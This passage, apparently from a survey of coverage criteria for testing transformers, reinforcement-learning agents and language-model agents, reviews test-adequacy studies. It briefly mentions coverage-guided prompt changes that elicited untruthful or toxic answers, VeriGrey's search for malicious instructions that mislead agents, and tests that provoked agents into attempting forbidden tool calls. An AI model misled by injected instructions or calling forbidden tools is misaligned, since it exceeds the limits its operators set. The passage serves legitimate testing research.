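Counting only recorded states and transitions, as DeepStellar does, makes full coverage possible in principle, but size remains a problem. Suppose a tester builds the model from 100,000 texts of 100 tokens each, with a grid so fine that every vector gets its own box. The model then has 10 million states, and the 11,484 test texts can cover at most 11.5% of them.

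The choice of those texts also matters more than it did for small recurrent networks, whose developers could run the network on all the training data. *LeCov* notes that Llama 3.1 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. A tester can run the model on only a small sample of such a corpus, and a different sample would produce different requirements.

### Criteria designed for transformers

The 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues lists only one criterion for transformers, Mask Neuron Coverage. It applies multisection neuron coverage to the vectors that represent words and to the attention weights between pairs of words. A mask leaves out words and pairs that matter little to the model.

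*White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (Sekhon, Ji and colleagues, 2022) uses mask neuron coverage to shorten test suites from CheckList, a method for testing specific abilities of language models. The shortened suites had more than 60% fewer tests on average and kept the failing ones. This supports using the criterion to choose among existing tests, but it does not show that the criterion helps find new faults.

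*LeCov*, from 2024, has nine criteria for models that generate text:

- Four summarise each attention head's output by its mean, variance, skewness or kurtosis, and divide the range of that number into sections.
- Three count neurons that exceed a threshold at least once, exceed it more than $r$ times in one answer, or rank among the most active in their layer.
- Two divide the range of the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy or likelihood, into sections.

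Exceeding a threshold more than $r$ times implies exceeding it once, so when both neuron criteria use the same threshold, the second subsumes the first and rate dominance also holds. None of the nine criteria records the order of values, so an answer that goes from high to low uncertainty can score the same as one that goes from low to high.

*LeCov* used the criteria to guide changes to prompts. On LLaMA2-7B, an average of 76% of the coverage-guided tests produced an untruthful or toxic answer, compared with 57% for the baseline methods. On Vicuna, the figures were 49% and 43%. One baseline keeps new prompts at random, which makes it the fairest comparison for the effect of coverage. On one set of questions, that baseline reached 60% on LLaMA2-7B, while the simplest neuron criterion reached 86%.

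Other language models judged the answers. Some changes deleted random words from the prompt, and deleting a word like "not" can change the correct answer, so some of these failures may not be faults.

More recent evidence is less favourable. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven neuron-based criteria on transformers including BERT, GPT-2, LLaMA and T5. Altered texts that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than altered texts that did not, which suggests that coverage rose mainly because the texts were new. DeepStellar's speech experiment had produced a similar result on its coarsest grid.

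Coverage guidance raised the number of adversarial examples by 4.56% according to the study's abstract, but by 3.35% according to its introduction. The criteria were better at measuring diversity. They responded as expected to more widely spread inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and to a more even mix of categories in 30 of 33.

Ren and colleagues count the outputs of attention and feed-forward modules as neurons but exclude queries, keys and values, so their study does not directly measure the stored keys and values that serve as a transformer's memory. They also leave out sign-sign coverage because the computation it requires grows with the square of both the number of tests and the number of neurons. Even 10,000 tests give about 50 million pairs of tests to compare.

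Two other methods could provide test requirements, though neither was designed to. *ReGA* (2025) clusters activations related to safety and builds a Markov chain from them to detect harmful content. It does not give each token its own transition probabilities, because the vocabulary is too large. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a long list. It finds which task-relevant features a dataset activates and generates data for the missing ones. A tester could require each feature to appear in at least one test, but would still need a separate rule for the order of features.

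No published experiment appears to use state or transition coverage of a language model's activations to judge a test suite. The activation-based criteria above require access to the model's internals, so outside testers can apply them only to models with published weights.

### Reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. Its environment has a state, such as the position and speed of a car, and testers can often read that state directly from a simulator.

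Guo and colleagues describe two groups of criteria for these agents. Trujillo and others adapted neuron coverage in 2020 by counting active neurons at each step, or cumulatively over many steps and runs. In 2024, Shi and others defined six criteria using the range of states and actions that the agent explored in training:

| Criterion | What the tests must reach |
|---|---|
| State boundary | The limits of the explored states |
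| k-multisection state | Each of the equal sections of the state space |
| Action boundary | The limits of the explored actions |
| k-multisection action | Each of the equal sections of the action space |
| State-action | Each possible pair of state and action |
| Optimized state | Each combination of sections for one, two or more state variables |

Optimized state coverage helps control the number of requirements. With six state variables and five sections for each, the full grid has $5^6 = 15{,}625$ boxes. Covering every combination of sections for each pair of variables takes only $15 \times 25 = 375$ requirements, and a single state meets 15 of them. Full-grid coverage implies this pairwise coverage, but not the reverse.

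State-action coverage resembles transition coverage, but neither subsumes the other in general. Suppose one abstract state contains all speeds from 50 to 60 km/h. Braking from 59 to 52 leaves the car in that state, while braking from 52 to 45 moves it to the next state down. Both tests cover the same state-action pair but different transitions. Conversely, braking and coasting may cause the same transition. Du and colleagues likewise describe transition coverage as incomparable with input space coverage, which pairs abstract states with groups of inputs.

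If each pair of abstract state and action always leads to the same next state, as in the turnstile, state-action coverage does subsume transition coverage. However, full state-action coverage may be impossible for a well-trained agent. For example, the agent should never accelerate towards a nearby obstacle, so a test that covers that pair has probably found a fault.

Environment states also leave out the agent's memory. A robot may reach the same junction after seeing a sign that points left or one that points right. If the recorded state contains only the robot's position, both visits count as the same state, even though the robot must act differently. None of the six criteria combines the environment's state with the hidden state of the agent's network.

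Researchers have also measured how thoroughly testing explores an environment's state space. An early method, described in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), first projects the states onto fewer dimensions. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) introduces CureFuzz, a tool that searches for new scenarios. To compare it with earlier tools, its developers divided each dimension of the environment's state into bins and measured how much of the resulting grid each tool covered. CureFuzz compared well in several environments and at several bin counts. The developers also counted crashes and distinct types of crash.

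### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent can call tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, and may hand a task to another agent. Testers can record these events without looking inside the model. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, turn the declared structure of such a system into a graph and define four criteria:

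- agent coverage: each agent that the system can reach takes part in some test;
- allowed-tool coverage: each agent uses each tool it may use;
- restricted-tool coverage: each ban on a tool produces explicit evidence, such as a refusal or a blocked call;
- delegation coverage: each permitted handover between agents occurs.

The example is an airline's customer service system, where one agent sorts requests, one answers questions and one changes seats. It has 13 requirements, one for each of the three agents, two allowed tool uses, four restricted tool uses and four delegations.

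Agent coverage corresponds to state coverage and delegation coverage to transition coverage, so delegation coverage subsumes agent coverage if at least two agents are reachable.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh used a language model to write test requests and allowed it up to five attempts per requirement, with feedback from each run. In one case, three requests involving Spanish did not trigger a handover to the Spanish-speaking agent because the first agent answered them itself. The fourth invited a transfer and succeeded.

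Across ten systems, the tests met 45 of 65 allowed-tool requirements and 31 of 41 delegation requirements. These totals come from the detailed results and differ from those in the abstract, which are 54 of 75 and 36 of 48. Most of the unmet requirements involved targets several handovers away, agents with overlapping roles, or listed tools that the test software could not call.

For restricted tools, the experiment counted attempted forbidden calls, so a lower score was better. The tests provoked 23 of a possible 248 attempts, in six of the ten systems. Each experiment ran once, with GPT-4.1 mini and simulated tools, so the results are weak evidence of how often such failures would occur in real use.

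*Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (2025) introduces StateGen, which creates programming tasks that require a sequence of API calls. Its adjacent transition coverage applies to pairs of consecutive calls, while pair transition coverage applies to calls linked by a shared state. Tests that a language model wrote without StateGen had lower adjacent transition coverage than randomly generated ones.

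*VeriGrey* (2026) uses whole sequences of tool calls to guide a search for malicious instructions that can mislead an agent. Each call's label includes its arguments, such as the file the agent read. The number of possible labels has no practical limit, so new sequences can guide the search, but a coverage percentage would not be meaningful.

A tester can get a finite list of states by grouping similar steps. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) clusters an agent's reasoning steps, tool calls and observations into states such as "plan" and "tool result", then builds a Markov chain from them. The paper also checks whether the next state depends only on the current one. It uses the chain to estimate reliability, but a tester could also apply DeepStellar's state and transition criteria to it.

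Part of an agent's state is also in the ordinary program that runs the model, where branch coverage applies directly. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examines the branches in such programs that depend on the model's output. Existing tests exercised both outcomes for 38% of the branches that handle tool actions, 22% of those that depend on the agent's accumulated context, and 18% of those that handle error recovery. The study attributes larger gaps in coverage partly to the difficulty of recreating a context that changes as the agent runs.
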